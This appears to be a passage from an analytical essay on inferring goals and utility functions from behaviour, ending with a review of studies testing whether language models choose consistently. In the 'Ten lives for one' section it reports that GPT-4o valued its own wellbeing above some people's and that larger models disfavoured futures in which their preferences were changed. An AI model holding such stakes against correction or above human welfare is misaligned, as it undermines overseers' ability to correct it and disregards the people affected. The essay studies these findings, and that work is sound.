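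In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical behaviourism under the name "mindless economics". They held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim does not follow from the first. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist whose only evidence is choices can likewise have a theory about what caused those choices.

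Dietrich and List use a version of Sen's polite guest, who never takes the largest apple on offer. The guest may have a complicated ranking in which the appeal of an apple depends on what else is on offer, or may like big apples but obey a rule against taking the biggest. Both explanations fit the choices. Dietrich and List think there can still be a fact about which is correct, and that we can look for it by asking the guest or by watching what the guest does in other situations.

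They also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to, unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of human decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that these exist. The argument is useful for machines because it can also give a negative answer. The best theory of the twitching robot would describe its motors and leave out utility, so the argument gives us no reason to think the robot has preferences.

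Dietrich and List identify preferences partly by their role in motivating an agent's actions. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that hypotheses of this kind amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, so there is no sharp line between mentalists and their opponents. That seems right about a mentalist who says nothing about preferences beyond this role. But even a claim about inputs and outputs covers situations the agent has never faced, so it goes well beyond a record of past choices.

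Richard Ngo raised a related problem in a comment under Grace's post on coherence. Her argument relies on an agent's actual preferences, but Ngo replied that nobody has explained what these are in a real machine. Grace suggested, roughly, that a preference tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour.

Ngo compares utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that theorems showing doctors how to ration care using such a score would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that such a score might help with rationing, but thought it would mislead anyone designing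 an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways. He thinks utility is similarly the wrong concept for designing advanced AI.

This is a good objection to treating theorems about utility as an account of how a machine works, but a weaker one to using them only to predict what the machine will do. The gap Ngo described remained in September 2026, when Levine wrote that a mathematical answer would need definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs.

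Adam Shimi suggested in the same discussion that the mistake is to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. A function that encodes only one exact course of events doesn't look like a goal. If we could say which functions do look like goals, learning that an agent maximises one of them might be informative after all.

### The red room

One reply to Shah is that, although every behaviour maximises some utility function, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser gives a shorter or easier prediction of its behaviour than treating it as a mechanism.

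Suppose an observer puts a robot down at 1,024 places in a building. From each place it can turn left or right, and only one turn leads to the red room. Writing down an arbitrary policy takes 1,024 bits, one for each place. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to the alternative is no shorter, because it also needs a bit for each place to record which turn scores 1.

If the robot always heads for the red room, anyone with a plan of the building can predict all 1,024 turns from the phrase "end up in the red room". At eight bits per character, the phrase's 22 characters take 176 bits, which is 848 fewer than the 1,024 needed to list the turns. There are only 2¹⁷⁶ strings of that length, and once we fix a way of reading them, each describes at most one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. So at most one policy in 2⁸⁴⁸ has such a short description, and a robot that turned at random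 would almost certainly not have one.

A description in terms of a goal has to be better than the best description of any other kind, as well as short. A robot that always turns left has an even shorter description, "turn left", which mentions no goal. The twitching robot also fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of each movement and then selects twitching. A chess program usually passes, because asking what would help it win is a far quicker way to predict its next move than working through the code with a pencil.

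How easy something is to predict depends on who is predicting it. People who know little about computers may predict their laptops best by supposing the laptops want something, but that is a fact more about the people than about the laptops. The length of the shortest description depends less on the observer. Changing the programming language the description is written in changes its length by at most a fixed amount, although that amount could be very large for a badly chosen language.

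Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways a policy could have arisen. In the first, someone picks a reward function at random and then a near-optimal policy for it. In the second, someone picks the policy itself at random. They divide the policy's probability under the first by its probability under the second. If the building has 100 rooms and we pick one at random as the goal, the red-room policy has a chance of 1 in 100. If we pick each turn at random, its chance is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. The ratio is enormous, but it depends on which reward functions we pick from. Xu and Rivera focus especially on functions that reward only a few states, because doing well on them usually requires planning ahead.

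Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out two problems with the compression test. If a system makes a single choice between two acts, its behaviour takes one bit to write down, and describing it in terms of a goal can't make that shorter. The test also depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water optimally, but it isn't trying to stop anything.

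### How strongly a mouse pursues cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies predictive usefulness. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and we want to know how strongly this suggests that the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

We first need to know what a mouse pursuing cheese would do, allowing for mistakes. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies give each act d the probability

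π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the agent observes, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the act, and the sum is over all available acts d′. The number β represents how reliably the agent picks the better act. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it stops making mistakes. (With several decisions in a row, a value that takes later choices into account replaces the expected utility.)

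The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In settings like these, we can write it as

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum is over the agent's decisions, n is the number of acts available at each, and E_π is the average over what the agent does under its policy π. So MEG measures how much better we can predict the agent if we assume it pursues U, with whatever β fits best, than if we assume it acts at random.

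If the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1, the formula gives a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^−β) for moving towards the cheese, which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, about −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

| Moves towards the cheese | Best β | MEG | MEG in bits |
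|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | ln 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20% | −ln 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 | 1 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a mouse's results are an accident. They note that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

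Measured in bits, MEG is closely related to compression. The robot that heads for the red room scores one bit for each of its 1,024 choices. If it took the correct turn only 80% of the time, it would score about 285 bits. But MEG does not subtract the length of the goal's description, so a utility function that just rewards whatever the robot does would also score 1,024 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by deciding in advance which variables U may depend on, and leaving out the agent's own acts. If U can depend only on which room the robot ends up in, it can't just list the robot's turns. A constant U scores zero, because it makes every act equally good and so predicts no better than guessing. But the score depends on which variables we choose. If we leave out the one the agent cares about, the score may be low even though the agent has a definite goal.

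The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the real one. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching a target area in a small grid, then enlarged the area from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies now reached the target by accident. When they searched a wide class of utility functions instead, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it behaved as though only those squares were its goal.

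MEG also can't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a final result only through an intermediate one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. For example, if a machine can affect the number of paperclips only through how much money it has, its behaviour is at least as good evidence that it wants money as that it wants paperclips.

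Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, it might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Working out what each mouse should do, given what the other expects, soon becomes too hard to compute. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes only how well somebody's model fits the system.

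This conclusion seems too strong. The choice of model is partly up to us, but whether the mouse's behaviour fits a given model is a matter of fact. We can also often tell two possible goals apart by changing the situation, for example by feeding the mouse something else first.

### Moving the cheese

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock in the pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

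In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. The mouse tries to go right, but we can't tell why from this choice alone.

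Now suppose we change the situation and let the mouse learn about the change. We could put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. Or we could leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. In both cases, trying to go left now gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese.

| Why the mouse goes right | Original set-up | Cheese mostly on the left | Ice usually reverses the move |
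|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | right | right | right |
| It likes the right-hand square | right | right | left |
| It wants cheese | right | left | left |

The original behaviour fits all three explanations, but the mouse's responses to the two changes distinguish between them. Those responses are therefore much better evidence of a goal than a longer record of the mouse going right.

Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learnt by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has finished, although the training process is. But a trained system might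 still notice that its controls now work in reverse, or read about it, and adjust. To test such a system fairly, we have to make changes that it can detect.

Jørgensen and colleagues use similar causal models to ask when a group has a goal of its own. Their models distinguish variables, such as a country's level of pollution, from mechanisms, which are the rules that determine how each variable responds to the others. A mechanism counts as an agent with utility function U if its response maximises U however the other mechanisms are set. This condition is demanding if U is not constant, because the response must be the best one even in situations that have not arisen. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group whose members never change how they respond cannot be a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose own response sometimes changes.

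A group may also have a goal that none of its parts has. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions that a second component, the critic, scores highly. Training makes the critic better at predicting the reward. Neither component maximises the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple one-step case that the two together respond as a reward-maximising agent would. Someone who searched each component separately for the goal might therefore miss it.

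They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with the utility function

U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five, and A, B and D are constants for each country. They compared the results with a baseline forecast that nothing would change.

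| How each country decides | Change in error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

So describing a country as having a goal was useful under the first two rules and worse than useless under the third. A constant utility function could never fail in this way. But the failure is evidence only against utility functions of this form, and some other function might have done better.

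### Goals and mistakes

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a goal from behaviour. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are usually many. These include constant and rescaled rewards, and Martin notes in *Lecture6 IRL* that some extra rewards can also be added along the way without changing the best policy.

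For example, one robot might earn 10 points for reaching the red room. Another might earn the same 10 points, but also gain 4 for entering the hallway and lose 4 for leaving it. Both head for the red room. But if someone locks the red room, the first robot has no reason to go anywhere, while the second still has a reason to enter the hallway and stay there.

Watching an agent in more environments helps with this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough class of environments removes all the ambiguity except harmless rescaling. In practice we see an agent in only a few environments, and it may have false beliefs about them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*,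 derive limits on how well we can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its observed behaviour alone, even if we know that it acts on a model of the world.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own result is about agents that make mistakes, and it is more troubling because observing the agent in every environment would not help. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π still has to find the right pair (p, R) among those with p(R) = π. But every reward function fits, because we can combine it with a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is.

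Take the smoker who really wants to quit but lights a cigarette anyway. All these pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

| What the smoker wants | How the smoker plans |
|---|---|
| Health, mostly | Sensibly, but giving in to cravings |
| The exact opposite | As above, but always working against the goal |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of what to do |
| To do whatever the smoker in fact does | By taking the best act at each moment |
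| To avoid doing whatever the smoker in fact does | By taking the worst act at each moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour is not the simplest, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

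Suppose this description takes a million bits. Each of the last three pairs in the table needs only a few more bits, for an instruction such as "give 1 to whatever the smoker does", so all three are about as short as any explanation can be. The pair with the opposite goal is about as long as the sensible one, because it is the sensible pair with two minus signs added.

The sensible pair probably needs extra information, because it has to specify which acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for chocolate and wine, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate the bias from the real preference in every price. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair needs this extra information, but they do not prove it. Their other conclusions assume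 a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short.

This doesn't conflict with the example of the red room. "End up in the red room" is a short description of the robot's turns, but a planner that ignores all rewards could use the same phrase to produce those turns. Compression gives us good reason to mention the red room when we describe the robot. To call reaching the room the robot's goal, we also have to assume the robot is fairly good at getting what it wants.

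MEG also relies on an assumption of this kind. Its formula treats mistakes as random and makes them rarer when more is at stake. This may suit a mouse that occasionally goes the wrong way, but not a smoker who tries to abstain and gives in every evening. If we searched for the utility function that best predicted the smoker's behaviour, we would probably conclude that the smoker wants to smoke in the evening.

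Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they are about what counts as acting reasonably, and say we cannot deduce them from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Without any of these assumptions, a machine that tried to help a person could do very badly. Whatever policy it followed, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

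One response is to look inside the agent, as mentalists recommend. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence, partly because an agent that has a goal may still fail for lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard are doubtful about looking inside. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a second program could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. This is weak evidence about agents, because sorting points into two groups does not require planning.

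Evidence from inside the machine could rule out some of the explanations in the table. If a machine predicts the results of its acts and compares them, it is not just following a fixed list. But we would still need an assumption about what counts as wanting. Many programs give each option a score and pick the option with the lowest. We could describe such a program as wanting high scores and always acting against that goal, and its code would be consistent with that description. We say it wants low scores because we assume that a goal is something an agent tends to achieve.

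## Whether language models choose as if they had a utility function

A language model is a program trained to continue text. In some ways it is a better subject for tests of consistency than a shopper or a mouse, because researchers can give it hundreds of thousands of choices and clear its memory after each one. They can also fix the list of outcomes in advance, so a utility function over that list can turn out to be wrong, unlike the one we wrote for the twitching robot.

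The studies so far suggest that models rank outcomes fairly consistently when the outcomes differ a lot from one another. The studies' findings conflict on how far this consistency extends and whether it grows as models become more capable.

### Comparing kayaks with asteroids

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, since models sometimes favour one position. There were too many possible pairs (124,750) to ask about them all, so a program selected pairs, concentrating on outcomes whose utilities seemed close.

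The answers varied from one occasion to the next, so they fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large numbers. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

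No utility function fits choices that go in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with a quarter if a model chose at random. The fitted utilities also predicted the models' choices well, and better for larger models.

This is more than a redescription of past answers, but the list makes the test rather easy, because a model with only a rough sense of which outcomes are good and which are terrible would avoid most circular preferences. The low figure is therefore good evidence that models rank outcomes coarsely, and weaker evidence that they choose consistently in close cases.

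Gambles are a harder test of whether a model chooses as if it had a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether the utility of each lottery matched the average utility of its prizes. The match was closer in larger models. They also trained linear predictors to estimate utilities from a model's internal activity, and in larger models these predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that utility may describe a state inside the model as well as summarising its answers. However, such a predictor can pick up information that plays no part in the choice.

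### Ten lives for one

The fitted utilities implied some disturbing values. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christbians' lives. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

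The researchers calculated these rates by asking about different quantities of each good and fitting a curve, U = a·ln N + b, where N is the quantity. Suppose a is 1 for lives in both countries, and one life in Japan has a utility 2.3 higher than one life in the United States. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a is 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives the same rate of ten to one. Most utilities in the study lay between about −3 and 3, so when a is small, a slight preference in the answers can produce a very large ratio.

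They did discard goods whose curves fitted badly. I would still put more trust in the direction of these biases than in their size.

Other results were less alarming. Most larger models gave low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, probably because their developers trained them on much of the same text. But larger models gave lower utility than smaller ones did to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that the models actively resist such changes.

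### Making an outcome slightly better

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from the earlier study. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a ladder of seven rungs, and had GPT-5.5 check that the order was clear. They then compared every rung with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, for a total of 420,000 questions per model.

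For each ladder and each comparison outcome, this gives seven win rates. A model passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next higher one. It fails if, for example, it chooses the fifth rung less often than the fourth against the same alternative.

The tests covered 16 configurations, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. On average, 59.5% of the sequences passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when a question offered a direct choice between two rungs of the same ladder, models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The models could evidently tell which version was better, but often failed to apply this when comparing each version with something else.

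It is hard to say how bad the 59.5% average is. A model that won or lost at random on each rung would pass only about 6% of the time, because just 8 of the 128 possible sequences never fall. But a model with a perfect ranking and an independent 7% chance of a mistake on each rung would produce a mistake-free sequence only about 60% of the time. The average is therefore what we might expect from a real ranking with occasional mistakes. Ajayi and colleagues also found that knowing the rung helped to predict held-out choices on about 95% of ladders.

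Their measure has two further problems. First, a model that rejected all seven rungs would pass, because its win rate would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had also written the ladders, had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of sequences with a clear upward trend, so some of its passes may be of this kind. The second problem affects the lowest score, which belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Its win rates came from exact probabilities instead of counted answers, so even a tiny dip could count as a failure.

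Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are not just noise, because they cluster in subjects such as religion and personal freedom, on which the training text contains real disagreement. This is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

### Identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tried to read utilities directly from the numbers a model uses to choose its words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a score u and chooses token i with probability

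P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. If "A" scores 2 points more than "B" and τ is 1, the odds in favour of "A" are e², or about 7.4 to 1. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to treating the scores as utilities, adding a certain kind of random noise to each, and choosing the option with the highest total.

The equivalence holds for all models that choose tokens this way, even erratic ones, so it cannot show that a model has stable preferences. A model has stable preferences only if its scores stay consistent when the question changes.

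They tested this in June 2026 on twelve models, none of which used step-by-step reasoning and several of which were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models chose between investment portfolios by answering with a single token, knowing only each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They had access to the token scores for seven models with public weights, and estimated the probabilities for the other five mostly from repeated answers.

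| Test | What counts as failure | Questions per open model | Scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with something other than a listed label | 7,786 | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Favouring one of two identical portfolios | 170 | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a lower return and more risk | 680 | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Choosing in a circle | 1,080 | 0.857 to 1 |
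| Continuity | Never reaching indifference as one portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better | 660 | 1 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Changing the odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, appears | 930 | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster found that the models responded consistently to economic content, such as returns and risks, but also to irrelevant features, such as an option's position or a portfolio that nobody should want. Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for example, almost always chose the same label when both labels stood for the same portfolio.

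This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide the choice between two that are almost equally good. To keep it out of the other results, Buchanan and Foster asked questions in both orders and averaged the scores. A perfect monotonicity score therefore describes the average of two answers and does not guarantee that each was right.

The last test requires more than ordinary utility theory does. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. If a model initially favoured one portfolio by 99 to 1, such a change could leave it choosing that portfolio in about 87% of the cases where it chose either of the original two, so its ranking of them would be the same. The failures are therefore evidence against treating the scores as a precise measure of how much a model prefers something, but not necessarily against the model having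 a stable ranking.

All twelve models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster summarise each one with the utility function V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates of β range from about 0.003 for the smaller Qwen 3 model to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Given a choice between a 6% expected return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% expected return with a standard deviation of 35%, Qwen would tend to choose the second and Ministral the first. If someone asked either model to invest for them without mentioning risk, it would apply its own level of risk aversion.

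### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with general ability, which they measured with a standard test of knowledge. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern in newer models. These are the shares of sequences that passed their ladder test:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
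| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also cites Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but considerably fewer in models that reasoned for longer.

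The two results on scale may be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues included some very small models, which may have had trouble interpreting the question. Consistency could rise steeply with scale until a model can interpret the question, and then depend more on its training.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite trend, which he called the "hot mess" theory: more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and a single goal describes them less well. The original evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. But the survey measured impressions, and people may know more about a famous person's contradictions than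 about an ant's.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, looked for the effect in models' mistakes. They divided each model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. They measured incoherence as the share of error due to variance.

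Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. A drop in incoherence as models reasoned for longer or grew larger would have been evidence against the theory.

Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on every task. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among a model's answers to the same question, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

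Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A separate experiment used small networks trained to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so the remaining error became more incoherent.

A model can become less erratic overall while variance makes up a larger share of its error. If bias and variance each contribute 4 to the error, incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is 50%. If a better model cuts bias to 1 and variance to 2, incoherence rises to 67%, even though variance has halved.

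The study also measures mistakes on questions with known answers, and such mistakes are different from inconsistent preferences. Someone with perfectly consistent aims may still guess differently each time they are asked a question they cannot answer. Hägele and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting the leading models state probabilities for the multiple-choice options, so an uncertain model could have expressed the same uncertainty every time.

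Hägele and colleagues' finding about long reasoning seems to conflict with the benefit of reasoning in the ladder test. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget seems to help a little, while an unusually long chain of thought may be a sign that the model is struggling. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, roughly in proportion to their number. This works well for exam questions, but an agent usually cannot take an action in the world several times and average the results.

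So far, there is no good evidence that greater capability reliably makes models either more or less coherent. The tests measure different things, and even for a single test the trend depends on which models and questions researchers choose.

### Training models to be consistent

Developers could also reward consistency directly. Andrews proposes giving a model invented choices, measuring how far its answers depart from an axiom, and penalising the departure during training. Nobody has to decide which answers are right, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other.

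One penalty uses GARP, the consistency test for purchases. In our earlier example of a failure, the agent paid 10 for each bundle when the other would have cost 8. If we count only 80% of each budget, which is 8, the other bundle no longer costs strictly less than the budget, and the contradiction disappears. The agent's efficiency score is therefore 0.8, and its penalty is 0.2.

Another penalty applies to beliefs. The agent that was 60% confident of both rain and no rain was certain to lose 20p on two £1 tickets, so its penalty is 0.1. A third penalty tests whether the model's beliefs and preferences together fit expected utility, by having it divide money between assets that pay out in different circumstances.

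Some models already do well on simple versions of these tests. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 had average efficiency scores above 0.997 when dividing budgets between two goods. Harder tests would need many more budgets as well as more goods, because adding goods alone makes GARP easier to pass, as Crawford and Tian showed. Consistency may also have other benefits. In research by Paleka and colleagues, models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

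However, Andrews warns that a model's beliefs and values "could be terrible" even if it satisfies every axiom of expected utility. The tests don't compare its utility function with what people care about. A model asked to divide a hospital's budget would have no GARP penalty if it spent everything on office furniture, whatever the prices. A model that was certain of snow every day in July would have no penalty for its beliefs. If developers trained on these penalties alone, the model might learn extreme answers like these because they are an easy way to avoid contradictions. Andrews therefore wants to use the penalties only alongside other training signals.

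Buchanan and Foster provide a mild example of the same problem. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other to be fairly averse to it. On new questions, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Given a choice between a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 45%, the almost indifferent copy would favour the 12% portfolio and the risk-averse copy would favour the 6% one. Both copies did well on most of the six tests, so an investor could not use the tests to choose between them.

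Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use consistency to predict what people will buy. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing random purchases and keeping only those that satisfied GARP. They trained Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, on these shoppers and tested it on 154 real people who had each made 50 choices in an experiment.

After seeing a person's first 35 choices, the trained model predicted the next choice with 31% less error than the original model, and the next five to fifteen with 17–18% less. Only 20 of the 154 people passed GARP themselves, so consistent examples can help predict people who are only roughly consistent. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the examples' consistency and how much from seeing so many prices and budgets. Nor are they evidence about Chronos-2's own values, since its task was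 to forecast other people's choices.

Aguiar and Kashaev have doubts about Andrews's proposed penalty. It could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. They also cite evidence that the efficiency score depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Training on consistent examples avoids these problems but does not guarantee a consistent model.

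### Roles and forced answers

When a model passes tests like these, we can use its answers to some questions to predict its answers to similar ones. How much we can learn from this about its values depends on whether its answers stay the same when we ask in a different way.

Changes of wording often make little difference overall. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and its smaller version their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and in the middle of programming work, and the fitted utilities remained strongly correlated. But a correlation over such varied outcomes can stay high even if many choices between outcomes of similar utility change. In the ladder test, rewording an outcome to make it slightly better sometimes made a model less likely to choose it. Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all the randomness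 from a model's answers, so most of these reversals probably came from the wording.

A change of role can matter much more. Mazeika and colleagues told a Llama model that it was one of several American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers in each role. The correlation between its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, but between Sanders and Donald Trump it was 0.13. The network was the same each time, so a fitted utility function describes a model in a role. Knowing how a model ranks outcomes as a helpful assistant may be little help in predicting how it will choose when a user has asked it to be someone else.

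Andrews therefore suggests testing one role at a time, since a model that plays a cautious investor and then a reckless one is not inconsistent. But it should give the same answer when the same problem is described differently. Someone has to decide which differences count, as with Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

Forced choice raises another problem, because a model has to answer "A" or "B" even if it cannot rank the options. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. They averaged the answers over both orders of the options, so that a model that always chose the same letter counted as evenly split, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices better.

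But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way. As with the two careers, slightly improving one option could distinguish a gap from indifference. Some of the reversals on the ladders could also be arbitrary choices between outcomes that the model does not rank. They would then be evidence against completeness, not transitivity. The completeness test for portfolios cannot detect gaps, because either label counts as a pass.

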